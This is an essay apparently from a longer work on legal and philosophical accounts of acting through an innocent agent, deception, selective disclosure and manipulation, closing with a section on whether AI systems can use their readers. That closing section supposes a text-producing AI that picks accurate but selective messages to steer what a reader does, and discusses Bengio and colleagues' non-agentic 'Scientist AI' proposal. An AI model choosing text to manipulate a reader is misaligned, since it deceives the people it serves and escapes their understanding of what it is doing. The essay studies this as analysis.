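The attribution account starts from the maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself. It is attractive because it covers crimes that consist in doing something rather than causing a result. A thief has to take property, and a burglar has to enter a building. If Fagin stays at home while Oliver Twist, aged under ten, takes a handkerchief, Fagin can be the thief only if the law treats Oliver's act as Fagin's own.

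Alldridge thinks this violates the principle of legality, under which the state may punish people only for conduct that falls squarely within a defined crime. He calls people convicted this way "constructive" perpetrators. Fagin procured thefts and handled stolen goods. In Alldridge's view, an indictment for stealing a handkerchief accuses Fagin of something he did not do, and it is unjustified even though what he did was equally bad.

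Alldridge separates result-crimes from conduct-crimes. Murder is a result-crime, and Michael's conviction needs no legal fiction because she handed over the laudanum intending the baby to die, and he died of it. Theft and burglary are conduct-crimes, and Alldridge finds a problem of timing with them. A thief must have the guilty intention when he takes the property, but Fagin may be asleep when Oliver takes the handkerchief. A court could ask what Fagin intended when he sent the boy out, but courts already ask that about accessories.

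Alldridge finds support in *Pratt v Martin* (1911), where the judges said that a man who sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it himself. He compares this remark to pointing out that the emperor has no clothes, and sees no reason to decide differently if a burglar sends in a child or a trained monkey.

Alldridge explains the doctrine historically. English law held that nobody could be an accessory unless there was a principal whom a court could convict, and until 1826 it also kept some form of the rule that the principal had to be convicted first. Early judges therefore had to either convict a poisoner as the principal or let her go. He would remove the difficulty by making an accessory's guilt depend on a wrongful act instead of a principal who can be convicted. Oliver is too young to be guilty, but taking the handkerchief is still wrongful, so Fagin can be an accessory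 to it.

Kadish saw no moral objection to extending innocent agency to conduct-crimes, and called the limits on it "wholly technical". Alldridge considers giving people fair warning of what the law forbids to be more than a technicality.

Williams replied in 1992 that the doctrine of innocent agency makes the instigator the perpetrator, not an accessory to something that is no crime, and that courts may use it only where they can properly regard the agent's act as the instigator's. Ordinary rules of causation can deal with the doctrine's limitations, so in his view nobody has to choose between innocent agency and causation.

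Alldridge (1992), in *Common Sense, Innocent Agency, and Causation*, replied to Williams in the same issue of the journal. Williams had pointed out that English law lets prosecutors charge an accessory as a perpetrator. Alldridge said this is a rule of procedure, and the prosecution must still generally allege that somebody committed the crime. He also objected that the doctrine in the draft Criminal Code for England and Wales went far beyond the natural sense of words.

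The two men agree about the verdict on Michael, which matters for advisers because death, injury and damage to property are all results. Alldridge also has the stronger argument about language, because Fagin did not enter a house if he was at home in bed. But his remedy has a gap, because it is hard to say what wrongful act Daniel Swain committed when he collected farm equipment that he believed he had bought. If he committed none, McAlevy, who had sold him a relative's property, has nothing to be an accessory to. A court must then either attribute the collecting to McAlevy or wait for the legislature to change the offence. Alldridge would probably choose to wait, because he thinks judges should not repair badly drafted statutes.

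### Controlling the event

Claus Roxin argued for control by attacking two rival theories. One treats everyone who causes the prohibited result as a perpetrator, unless the Code makes an exception. Gründel (2026) explains in *Die mittelbare Täterschaft als Zurechnungsbegrenzung* (roughly, "indirect perpetration as a limit on attribution") that most German scholars reject this theory because the Code defines a perpetrator as someone who "commits" the offence, not someone who "causes the result".

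Under the other theory, a person is a perpetrator rather than a helper if he wanted the crime as his own. This led to some strange decisions. In 1940 the Reichsgericht thought that a woman who had drowned her sister's newborn baby might be only a helper, because she had acted in her sister's interest. In 1962 the BGH convicted Bohdan Stashinsky, a Soviet agent who had killed two Ukrainian exiles with a poison gun, only as an accessory to the men in Moscow who had sent him.

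In *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (1963), Roxin answered that the perpetrator is the central figure in the events that make up the crime, usually because he controls them. Stashinsky had control because he fired the gun. A doctor who gives a nurse a poisoned syringe and calls it a painkiller has control in another way. The nurse could put the syringe down, but she does not know she has any reason to, so only the doctor can knowingly decide whether the patient lives.

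A person who hires a killer is not usually the perpetrator. The killer's own decision explains this better than predictability does, because however likely the hirer has made the death, he must still wait for the killer to decide on it.

The control test is less helpful when the intermediary understands part of what he is doing. Roxin and his opponents disagree about the gunman tricked into shooting the wrong man, and they will not settle it by examining more closely who had control, because they first need to decide which mistakes deprive a person of control over a decision. Roxin himself treated control as an open concept, to be filled in by working through types of cases, rather than as a formula that would yield the answer.

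### Doing without the borrowed act

As a student, Gründel could not see why German lawyers needed the idea of a victim as a "tool against himself". If A lays a bear trap and B steps into it, B's step is part of what happens. If A throws a spear at a running man, the man's running also brings him into its path. If A shoots at a man who is standing still, the man's breathing may move his chest a few millimetres, so that the bullet enters a lung instead of glancing off a rib. It would be absurd to say that A committed the shooting through the victim, but Gründel found it hard to say where the line should fall, or why it mattered, since in every case A had done something that caused the injury.

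He extends this idea to cases with three people. In his view, courts need not attribute the intermediary's conduct to anyone. The first actor is liable because of the danger he himself created, provided that the law still ascribes the result to him despite what the intermediary did. Committing an offence "through another" then becomes a special case of committing it oneself. To decide whether the result is still ascribed to the first actor, a judge asks whether the intermediary intervened on her own responsibility and whether the first actor remains responsible as a perpetrator. The second question depends mainly on who actually had control, although rules in the Code can shift the responsibility.

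Suppose A has poisoned the porridge that F is about to serve, but changes his mind and tells her about the poison. If F serves it anyway, she does so on her own responsibility. Gründel would allow A to withdraw from his attempted crime by restoring F's responsibility in this way. The prevailing opinion in Germany has not so far recognised this form of withdrawal. A might still be liable on some other ground.

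Gründel, working from German law, reaches roughly the same view of result-crimes as Alldridge, and both are persuasive on this point. A judge can ask what danger Michael created and whether the nurse knowingly took it over, without pretending that the nurse's hand was Michael's. But Gründel still relies on control as the main test of who is responsible as a perpetrator. He also needs a long part of the book to deal with offences that have no causal chain, or whose wording rules out committing them through somebody else.

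### Doing harm and enabling it

Philosophers who write about killing and letting die distinguish doing harm from enabling it. In Philippa Foot's version, a person does harm by starting or sustaining a harmful sequence of events. A person who only removes an obstacle to a sequence already under way allows the harm, which later writers often call enabling. For example, someone who pushes a boulder towards a village does harm, while someone who drags away a log that would have stopped a rolling boulder enables it. Many of these philosophers think doing harm is harder to justify than enabling it.

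Nothing threatened Michael's baby until she supplied the laudanum and lied about it, so on this test she does the harm. A neighbour who leaves a medicine cabinet unlocked enables harm if a determined poisoner then takes laudanum from it. But someone who hires a killer also starts a sequence that ends in a death. To distinguish hiring a killer from what Michael did, one has to add that the killer starts a new sequence by deciding to kill, while the deceived nurse does not.

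Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, gives a reason for adding it. He holds that principals and accomplices both make a causal difference to the world, but accomplices make theirs through principals. Unlike Kadish and Williams, he thinks that a man who pays a hitman causes the victim's death. In Gardner's view, the man still does not kill the victim, because to kill is to cause a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. Gardner says the same of torturing, destroying and igniting.

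His deeper argument is that each of us is directly responsible for our own actions, and responsible for other people's only so far as ours contribute to them. He argues that calling the paymaster the killer would erase the hitman's role as a responsible agent, since "there can be only one" killer.

This account works for the hitman but not for the deceived nurse. Gardner accepts that a person can kill by accident and without fault. If the nurse is such a killer, then on his definition Michael merely contributed to somebody else's killing, which is the conclusion the doctrine of innocent agency exists to avoid. The definition needs to be amended so that the earlier actor counts as a mere contributor only if a later actor is answerable for the death as a killing. This seems to keep the point of Gardner's argument, because calling Michael the killer takes no responsibility away from a nurse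 who had none.

Gardner, in *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, defends what he calls causal pluralism, the view that accomplices contribute to their principals' acts in causally different ways. Capps, by contrast, argues that being guilty of a crime can only mean having committed it. He cites the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Her critics denied that the bombings were massacres, but Capps knows of nobody who seriously replied that the pilots had committed them and Truman had not. This is a fair observation about presidents, but Truman gave orders to an air force, so he is more like the leaders for whom Roxin devised control through an organisation than like someone who offers advice.

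### The wrong to the nurse and the wrong to the baby

Michael wronged two people, and some of the confusion about instruments comes from running the two wrongs together.

Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), forbids using a person merely as a means. One of his examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he never will. Kant says that the lender cannot possibly agree to being treated this way. Christine Korsgaard, in *The Right to Lie* (1986), takes "cannot" literally. A lender who knew that the promise was false could still hand over the money, but he would be giving it away, not lending it. The deception works only while he does not know about it, so he never gets the chance to agree. Korsgaard holds that lying treats someone's reason as a tool, just as physical coercion treats his person as one.

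She also concludes that someone who appeals honestly to another person's reason has done his part, and that responsibility for what follows passes to the other person. In her view, a liar tries to settle the outcome himself, so he has to regard the results as his own, good or bad. Her conclusion comes close to the idea behind innocent agency.

Derek Parfit objected in *On What Matters* (2011) that we often rightly treat people in ways they have no chance to agree to. A surgeon, for example, may save an unconscious patient. Parfit preferred to ask whether a person could rationally consent if she knew the relevant facts and had the choice. He also doubted that using someone merely as a means is enough to make an act wrong. In his example, a gangster pays a woman for coffee. He regards her as he would a vending machine and would rob her if it were worth the trouble. His attitude is appalling,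 but he does not act wrongly in buying the coffee.

The first objection does not help Michael, since a decent nurse who knew the facts would hardly consent to poisoning a baby. The second matters more here because it suggests that the idea of using people cannot explain who killed the child. If a chemist had sold Michael harmless syrup by mistake, she would have used the nurse in the same way, and the baby would be alive. If she had put the laudanum in the baby's milk herself, she would have killed him without using anybody.

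The nurse can complain that Michael lied to her and used her to cause a death she may never stop thinking about, while the baby has lost his life. Her forgiving the lie would not make Michael any less a murderer, and she would still have a grievance if the baby survived.

When the intermediary is also the victim, the same person is wronged both by being used and by being harmed. That may be why German courts accept a less serious mistake as grounds for treating someone as a tool for harming himself than for treating a helper as a tool for harming others.

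### The nurse has her own reasons

The best objection to calling the deceived nurse an instrument is that, unlike a syringe, she decides what to do. Sarah Stephens thought about whether George needed medicine, decided that he did not, and put the bottle down. Even a nurse who believes Michael's story acts because it gives her a reason, and she could refuse. If acting for reasons separates people from tools, then lying to her does not make her a tool.

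Philosophers of action can answer this with Anscombe's argument, in *Intention* (1957), that a person may do something intentionally under one description and not under another. She imagined a man pumping water into a house's tank from a source that somebody has poisoned. If he doesn't know about the poison, he intentionally works the pump and fills the tank, but the same arm movement unintentionally poisons the people in the house. Similarly, the nurse intentionally gives medicine but unintentionally poisons a baby, since all her reasons are for giving medicine and only Michael has a reason for the poisoning.

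So the nurse is still a thinking person who is responsible for whatever she does knowingly, such as giving three times the dose because she wants a quiet night. She is Michael's instrument only for the part of the act that the lie concealed. This also explains how a suspicious nurse can be partly an instrument and partly to blame.

The reply needs one more step, because every act has descriptions that the person doing it doesn't know about. In an example that the philosopher Donald Davidson took from Shakespeare, Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the curtain but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Nobody would excuse him for not knowing who it was, because the objection is that he killed a man, and he knew he was doing that. The description that matters is the one that contains the reason against the act, such as "poisoning a baby" rather than "giving a baby medicine."

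People can still disagree about how much detail to include, as Roxin and his opponents do over the man who slashes an original painting he believes is a cheap copy. Roxin's opponents can accept everything Anscombe says and still reject his view of that case.

### A willing wrongdoer and a lie about the motive

Suppose Mark believes his former business partner, Paul, cheated him, and asks Julia, an accountant, to go through the books. She finds nothing wrong. But she has her own grudge against Paul, so she tells Mark that Paul stole £40,000 and suggests burning Paul's van. Mark has taken revenge this way before and needs little persuading. He knows whose van it is and that burning it is a crime, and he sets fire to it that night.

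| Account | Did Julia do the damage herself? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Causation (Kadish, Williams) | No, she is an accessory | Mark acted voluntarily and knew what he was burning |
| Causation (Feinberg) | She may well have caused it | How predictable Mark's reaction was |
| Attribution | No | Mark is guilty and acted on his own account |
| Control (Roxin) | No, she is an instigator | Mark knew what made the act a crime, and the decision was his |
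| Gründel | Probably not | Mark seems to have intervened on his own responsibility |
| Doing and enabling harm | Disputed | Whether Mark's decision began a new sequence |
| Gardner | She helped to cause it, but she did not destroy the van | Mark destroyed it |
| Capps | Yes, if she is guilty of the crime at all | Being guilty of a crime means having committed it |
| Kant, on Korsgaard's reading | She must regard the results as hers | Her lie made a tool of Mark's reason |

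Korsgaard's verdict differs from the lawyers' because a lie about motive can corrupt a person's reasoning as thoroughly as a lie about what is in a bottle. She is right about what Julia did to Mark. But Paul had a claim not to have his van burned whether or not he had stolen anything, and Mark knew enough to respect it. Parfit would presumably object mainly to the harm to Paul, and that objection would be just as strong if Julia had told Mark the truth and paid him to burn the van.

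Capps's verdict is the simplest, but if everyone guilty of a crime has committed it, then Julia, the paymaster and the poisoner who deceives a nurse have all done the same kind of thing. The law then needs another way to mark what is special about the nurse's ignorance.

Some lies that supply a motive also conceal a danger. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses an analogy that the Court of Appeal accepted when it first upheld Benjamin Field's conviction. A weak swimmer goes out to sea because a false friend promises to help him if he gets into difficulty. Because the promise is false, the swim is more dangerous than he thinks.

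Julia's case would change in a similar way if she had told Mark the van was empty, knowing that Paul's brother was asleep inside, and the brother had died in the fire. Mark would still be guilty of burning the van. But he would not have known that he was killing anyone, and Julia could then count as the killer under all three accounts: Kadish's rule, Roxin's theory and Gründel's criteria.

In a hard case, it is best to start with what the intermediary knew about the feature that made the act wrong. If he knew about it and was free to refuse, the adviser is an instigator or accessory, whatever else she lied about. If he did not know about it, causation is normally enough to show that she did the harm, and a court needs attribution only for offences that consist in doing something. Control is most useful when the intermediary partly understood, because the judge then has to ask who created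 the mistake and who kept directing him. Even so, control does not settle the Cat King case, where the policeman knew that he was stabbing an innocent woman but thought that he was allowed to. The court still has to decide whether he also needed to know that the act was not permitted.

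## Sorting lies, half-truths, silence and pressure

A judge does better to start with what the listener believed about her own act, and then work back to what the adviser said. Most people instead ask whether the adviser lied, and tend to excuse him if every sentence was true. But Julia lied to Mark about the missing £40,000, and burning the van was still Mark's own crime. Other advisers use someone as an instrument without saying anything false.

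### Three questions about six kinds of advice

Suppose Ruth is looking after a pond while her neighbour is abroad. The water has turned green, and she asks Owen, who keeps a garden shop, about a treatment for algae. Owen dislikes the neighbour and wants his prize fish dead. He knows that the treatment will probably kill them. Whatever Owen then says or does, a judge can ask:

1. What did Ruth falsely believe when she poured the treatment in?
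2. Did that belief concern the harmful character of the act, which here is that it would kill the fish?
3. Did Owen rely on it?

| What Owen does | Ruth's false belief | About the harm? | Does Owen rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement: he says the treatment cannot hurt fish | It cannot hurt fish | Yes | Yes |
| Misleading truth: he says he has sold hundreds of bottles without a complaint, but every buyer had a pond without fish | Other people's fish have survived it | Yes | Yes |
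| Selective disclosure: he shows her the four favourable studies out of ten | There are no other studies, so it is probably safe | Yes | Yes |
| Silence: she picks up the bottle herself and he takes her money | Whatever she had already assumed | Yes, if she assumed it was safe | Yes, if he noticed, but he may have had no duty to speak |
| Emotional pressure: he admits the danger and taunts her until she gives in | Perhaps none | No | He relies on her embarrassment |
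| Plain argument: he admits the danger and argues that the neighbour deserves it | None | No | No |

In the first three rows, Ruth is Owen's instrument, and he destroys the fish through her. In the last two, she knows what she is doing and can refuse, so she is the perpetrator and he is an instigator at most.

In *Manipulation*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein defines a lie narrowly, as a statement that the speaker does not believe but intends someone else to believe. A shopkeeper who wrongly thinks the treatment is safe tells Ruth something false but does not lie to her. Deception is broader, because it covers any way of intentionally causing a false belief, including with a true statement. In one of Sunstein's examples, an airline advertises a ticket for "just $199" and leaves out fees that bring the total to $299. In another, a seller truthfully tells a naive buyer that the house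 has needed no repairs for ten years, although it will need plenty in the next six months.

A misleading truth works differently from a selective disclosure. Owen's remark about complaints is worthless as evidence, and Ruth would see that at once if she knew who his customers were. But each of the four studies is evidence that the treatment is safe, and they mislead her only because she thinks there are no others.

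The answer to the third question is the hardest to prove, since only Owen knows what he was counting on. The "sunlight test" in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) helps here. An adviser's method passes if it could still work when the listener understood it. Owen could hardly persuade someone with the four studies if he mentioned that he was holding back six others, but he could argue openly about what the neighbour deserves.

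### Four studies out of ten

The effect of selective disclosure is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose the ten studies of the pond treatment are independent. Each has a 70% chance of reporting "safe" if the treatment is safe, and the same chance of reporting "dangerous" if it is dangerous. Six report "dangerous" and four report "safe". Before seeing any of them, Ruth thinks the treatment is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

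Each "safe" report multiplies the odds of safety by 7/3, because the chance of such a report is 70% if the treatment is safe and 30% if it is dangerous. Each "dangerous" report divides the odds by 7/3. If Ruth sees all ten, the four "safe" reports cancel four of the six "dangerous" ones. The remaining two bring the odds to 9 to 49, or about a 16% chance that the treatment is safe.

If Owen shows her only the four and she believes there are no others, she has nothing to weigh against them. Her odds rise to about 30 to 1, or a probability of about 97%.

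Ruth reasoned correctly from four genuine studies, but she falsely assumed that there were no others. That assumption is why she thinks the fish will live.

Owen did not need much luck either. Even if the treatment is dangerous, an average of three in ten such studies will find it safe, and three are enough to raise Ruth's confidence that it is safe to about 93%. The chance that he would have no favourable study to show her is about 3%. Anyone with a reasonably large and noisy body of evidence can usually find a few true items that support the conclusion they want.

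Ruth's estimate depends heavily on how she thinks the four studies reached her.

| What Ruth assumes | Her estimate that the treatment is safe |
|---|---|
| Only these four studies exist | 97% |
| Ten exist, Owen had room for just four, and he picked the best | 74% |
| There were even odds that only four exist, or that ten exist and Owen passes on every favourable one | 57% |
| Ten exist, and Owen has passed on every favourable one | 16% |

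In the second row, she has learned only that at least four of the ten were favourable. The chance of that is 99% if the treatment is safe and 35% if it is dangerous. In the last row, she can work out the results of the missing six without seeing them, so Owen gains nothing by hiding them.

These differences also affect Ruth's own guilt. If she is 97% sure, she has little reason to hesitate. If she is only 57% sure and pours the treatment in anyway, she is knowingly risking somebody else's fish, and she begins to resemble the nurse who smelled opium in the medicine.

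### A judge who is never fooled

An adviser can get a reader to do what the adviser wants even when the reader knows exactly how the evidence was chosen. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard demonstration. In its example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. He considers both mistakes equally bad, so he convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

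If the prosecutor offers no evidence, the judge always acquits, because each defendant is probably innocent. If he runs a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor may choose what kind of investigation to run, as long as he reports the result honestly. He can get more convictions with an imperfect investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent.

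Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones fail the test, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge therefore knows that a defendant who fails is as likely to be guilty as innocent. That is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60 who fail. She knows how the test is designed and that the prosecutor chose it to get convictions, and her estimate of the probability of guilt is correct every time.

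The trick works because unwelcome results leave the prosecutor no worse off. In 40 cases his own test proves that the defendant is innocent, but the judge would have acquitted those people anyway. She gains nothing from the investigation. It leads her to the right verdict for 70 defendants, the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits, but she would also have been right about 70 without it, by acquitting every innocent person.

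The result is less alarming if the judge convicts only when she is at least 90% sure. The prosecutor's best design then gets him about 33 convictions, and only about three of those people are innocent. The model also assumes that he cannot distort or hide a result once he has it. In real investigations, that is often the hardest condition to guarantee.

Kamenica and Gentzkow say their listener knows that the speaker chose the information "with the intent of manipulating her action for his own benefit". On the three questions, though, the judge is not anyone's instrument. She has no false belief about the risk she is taking, and if it is wrong to convict people on even odds, she and the prosecutor are both doing wrong. Ruth and the judge both do what somebody else wanted, but only Ruth has been deceived. Someone can also be deceived without acting any differently. If Ruth cared so little about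 the fish that she would have used the treatment on even odds, Owen's four studies changed her belief but not what she did.

The two cases also differ in whether the adviser risks making the listener less confident. A rational reader who understands the source cannot expect it to move her belief in a particular direction, because her revised estimates, averaged across all the possible results, must equal her original one. The judge's estimate rises from 30% to 50% in 60 of 100 cases and falls to zero in the other 40, so the average is still 30%. If Ruth trusts Owen, she can only become more confident, because he would never show her a study that made her less so. She could protect herself by asking whether he would have shown her a bad result if he had one.

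### A sceptic's view of missing evidence

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled what happens if buyers do ask. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more he sells. He may withhold any of the data and be as vague as he likes, but he may not say anything false. The buyer knows all this and can tell when he is holding something back. Milgrom showed that she will then assume the worst about whatever is missing, and that the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

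If sellers whose products score from one to ten all kept their scores to themselves, buyers would treat every product as average, so the seller with a ten would speak up. Buyers would then take silence to mean nine or less, which gives the seller with a nine a reason to speak, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. As *False Modesty* summarises the result, sellers have to reveal mediocre and even bad news so that buyers do not suspect something worse.

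This would be an excellent defence against advisers like Owen, but only if the buyer could check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". Ruth cannot check that, because she doesn't know how many studies there are. Milgrom pointed out that one could model a seller whose stock of data the buyer cannot verify, but he left that to others. He did examine a buyer who can take in only a few items. In that version, the seller can report his most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. Ruth is in this position in the 74% row.

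Silence is not always a bad sign either. According to research that Bond and Zeng (2018) cite, the restaurants with the highest ratings do not disclose their hygiene scores, while fairly good ones disclose theirs to stand out from the poor ones. A diner who reasoned like Milgrom's sceptic would therefore avoid some of the best restaurants.

Owen might say that Ruth should have been more sceptical, since everybody knows that shopkeepers praise their stock. Breakey takes this kind of defence seriously, though he discusses a milder case, in which the speaker sincerely believes what she is arguing for. Anna is discussing abortion with Bob and holds back some true facts about fetal development because she thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and considers it wrong only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. Jurors, for example, know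 that the rules keep certain evidence from them. People expect politicians and salespeople to give one side, and nobody expects a science teacher to present the case for a conspiracy theory. A speaker who is short of time may also stick to her best points, though that excuse is weaker in a long conversation.

The defence works if Ruth discounted what Owen showed her, but not if she took him for a neutral expert and he knew it. Breakey adds that persuaders are more convincing when they pose as honest brokers, so an adviser who has cultivated that impression can hardly complain that a client believed it. If Ruth was careless, that may count against her, but it doesn't excuse Owen.

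Anna's sincerity matters too. If she is right, Bob ends up believing something true, and his complaint is that she managed his thinking. A doctor may wrong a patient in the same way if he gets her to accept a safe treatment by leaving out a statistic that patients usually misunderstand, but he has not used her to cause any harm.

### When silence counts

An adviser who says nothing is much harder to hold responsible. Suppose Ruth takes the bottle off the shelf, pays and leaves, and Owen sees from her shopping that she has fish to look after. She is mistaken about the harm, and he is pleased. But she was mistaken before she came in, and she would have acted the same way if a machine had sold her the bottle. Criminal courts can convict someone for using a defect he did not cause, but they normally require him to have done something to exploit it.

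Criminal law generally treats silence as doing harm only if the person had a duty to speak. Under section 13 of the German Criminal Code, someone who fails to prevent a result is liable for it only if he was legally responsible for preventing it. English law reaches similar results case by case. Some of these duties come with a role. A doctor must warn her patient about a dangerous combination of drugs, but a stranger who overhears the patient planning to take them together usually has no legal duty to say anything.

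People can also come to have a duty to act by creating a danger, even innocently. In the English case *R v Miller*, a squatter fell asleep while smoking and woke to find his mattress smouldering. He moved to another room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the fire and did nothing once he knew about it.

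The same reasoning applies to advice that later turns out to be wrong. Suppose Owen honestly recommended the treatment on Monday and learned on Tuesday that it kills fish, while the bottle was still unopened in Ruth's shed. He did nothing wrong on Monday, but his advice put the fish in danger. If he decides not to phone her because he wants them to die, his silence should count against him. A court would not need to call Ruth his instrument, because he has failed in a duty of his own.

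Leaving something out while speaking about a subject is different from staying silent about it altogether. A seller who boasts of ten years without repairs has chosen to speak about the condition of the house, and what he omits changes what the buyer takes his words to mean. His statement is a misleading truth, which counts as deception even if he has no special duty to disclose.

A duty to speak also changes what silence conveys. If the law requires garden shops to warn customers about fish, and Ruth knows this, she will take Owen's silence to mean that the treatment is safe. Milgrom's buyer draws the opposite conclusion because his salesman has no duty to report bad news. So a judge has to know what someone was entitled to expect before deciding whether silence misled them.

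### Pressure, and what counts as manipulation

The three questions are hard to apply to emotional pressure because it may work without any false belief. If Owen taunts Ruth until she poisons the fish, she knows what she is doing, and a few taunts fall far short of a threat that would excuse a crime. Still, many people would say that Owen manipulated her, which raises the question of whether that makes her his tool.

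Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Three accounts are especially useful here.

Robert Noggle originally proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. His Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), describes his newer "Mistake Account", which adds a second kind of mistake, giving in to pressure against one's better judgment.

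Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that subverts another person's power to decide. By their definition, the target does not know how someone is influencing her and cannot easily find out.

In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that does not respect the victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he defined a statement as manipulative if it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" that capacity. He does not claim that any single definition covers every case.

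All three accounts condemn Owen's four studies. His influence is hidden, Ruth's belief is false, and she cannot reflect on evidence she does not know about. None of them clearly condemns the prosecutor, who deals with a fully informed judge.

They differ on one of Sunstein's test cases. A father who lives in a remote part of California wants his adult daughter to visit. He tells her that he raised her for all those years, that it was not always much fun for him, and that he may not live much longer.

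For Susser and colleagues this is not manipulation, because the daughter can see what her father is doing. The encyclopedia therefore treats guilt trips as a serious problem for their view. On Noggle's account, it depends on whether the guilt is deserved. If she has not visited for five years, some guilt may be appropriate, but if she was there last week, her father is trying to make her feel worse than she should. On Sunstein's account, it depends on whether he has left her room to think. His age is a real reason to visit and she can weigh it, but the reproach about her childhood seems designed to stop her from weighing anything.

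The accounts divide differently over graphic pictures on cigarette packets. Nothing about the pictures is hidden, and fear is a fitting response to lung disease, so neither Susser and colleagues nor Noggle should object. But the pictures might count as manipulation under Sunstein's earlier definition, since a frightening photograph may affect a smoker before he has reflected.

Noggle's account seems the best of the three for judging advisers, because its test is whether the feeling fits the facts, and that is usually what people dispute when they accuse someone of a guilt trip. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls his original version the most influential account but argues that it fails. Barnhill (2016) criticizes Sunstein's account, accepting that manipulation sometimes undermines reflection but questioning whether that defines it, partly because some of our responses are properly unreflective.

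A judge can leave much of this dispute alone, because manipulating someone is different from using them as an instrument. Suppose the father uses the same speech to get his daughter to tell an insurer that thieves took a ring still in his drawer. He may well have manipulated her, but she knows the claim is false and is free to refuse, so the fraud is hers and he is an instigator. A robber who makes a passer-by carry stolen goods at gunpoint does have an instrument, although most philosophers would call that coercion, not manipulation. *Autonomy and online manipulation* argues, against Susser and colleagues, that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. Whether the daughter lost any autonomy is a separate question that needs evidence.

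Manipulation and acting through an innocent agent also require different states of mind. The encyclopedia describes an example from the philosopher Kate Manne in which Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, which seems to be the point, though Joan does not consciously intend it. Joan may be manipulating her relatives, but nobody could unwittingly commit murder through an innocent agent.

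Manipulation matters more when the person who acts is also the one harmed. Pressure that would never excuse a crime can still prevent someone from freely deciding to die, as it did in the case of the eight-hour telephone call.

Framing true information is a borderline case. There is some evidence that patients more readily accept an operation if a surgeon says that 90% survive than if he says that 10% die. Some people defend such framing on the ground that the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a man on a packed underground train who cannot avoid bumping into people, but who uses that as cover for an avoidable shove that sends a rival for a job out of the door. The analogy shows that a surgeon can be at fault for how he frames a risk, but this does not make the patient his instrument, because she knows the odds either way.

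### Two opposite errors

An adviser who wants you to do something usually picks his words for their effect, but that alone doesn't mean he is using you. The philosopher Sarah Buss points out that much of the influence people call manipulative is harmless or even valuable, and gives courtship as an example. Claudia Mills has a better way to tell manipulation from other persuasion. She says that a manipulator treats reasons as levers, so that for him "a bad reason can work as well as, or better than, a good one". A campaigner who offers reasons she believes are good, and would stop if she found out they were bad, is not doing that, however much she wants to win.

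The error matters in practice because, if Owen's open argument made Ruth his tool, she would have an excuse for knowingly killing the fish. Sunstein's proposals for the law are correspondingly modest. In a later chapter of *Manipulation* (2025), he suggests starting with the worst practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in schemes that take people's money.

The opposite error is to treat every true statement as harmless. "Everything I told her was true" fully answers the charge of lying, but people often offer it as though it answered every other charge too. An inspector who checked Owen's four studies one at a time would find that each was genuine and that he had reported it accurately. She would not discover what he had done unless she also learned that there were ten studies and that he had left out six.

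## Testing whether an AI system is using its reader

A court could question Owen, read his messages and learn that he wanted the neighbour's fish dead. If a computer program had shown Ruth the same four studies out of ten, there would be no grudge to look for. Some people would even say that the program had done nothing, because it only displayed text and Ruth acted on it.

### Does a system that only gives information act?

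*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) offers the best case for saying that an AI system can answer questions without using its reader. It proposes building a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing aims in it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and output the probability that the answer is right.

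"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that a dangerous agent needs three things: intelligence, affordances (ways of changing the world) and goal-directedness, which means preferring one outcome to another. The system it proposes, Scientist AI, would be intelligent, but it would have no goals and could only output probabilities.

Their argument depends on such a system having little freedom to choose its answers. Given its theories and data, every question has a single correct probability. A perfectly trained system could output only that number, so it could not choose a different answer "intended to influence the world". If the correct probability that a valve will burst is 30%, the system outputs 30%, whether the reader then walks away or opens the valve.

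This argument is good for Scientist AI, but it does not extend to every system that produces only text. An ordinary chatbot can describe the same valve in thousands of accurate ways. Bengio and colleagues say that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals, but that developers typically give it some by training it further on instructions and human ratings. They also admit that a real Scientist AI would only approximate the correct probabilities, and that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and carrying out the answers.

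Even an AI system that only makes forecasts may be able to influence people, because a published election forecast can change how they vote. If developers reward the system for being right, it gets the same reward whether a forecast comes true because it was published or would have come true anyway. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose having the system answer questions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or does not affect anything.

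People can act by giving information, and it is hard to see why programs could not. The man who tried to drive N. to suicide by telephone used only words that day, and the BGH upheld his conviction. If a system outputs a message because of what the reader will do after reading it, the reader's actions are part of how the system gets its result. For example, a program can, in effect, open valves by advising a technician who usually follows its advice.

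Whether an AI system is using its reader depends on how the system selects its text. Lawyers would normally ask what the adviser knew and intended, but for a program they need some substitute for knowledge and intent.

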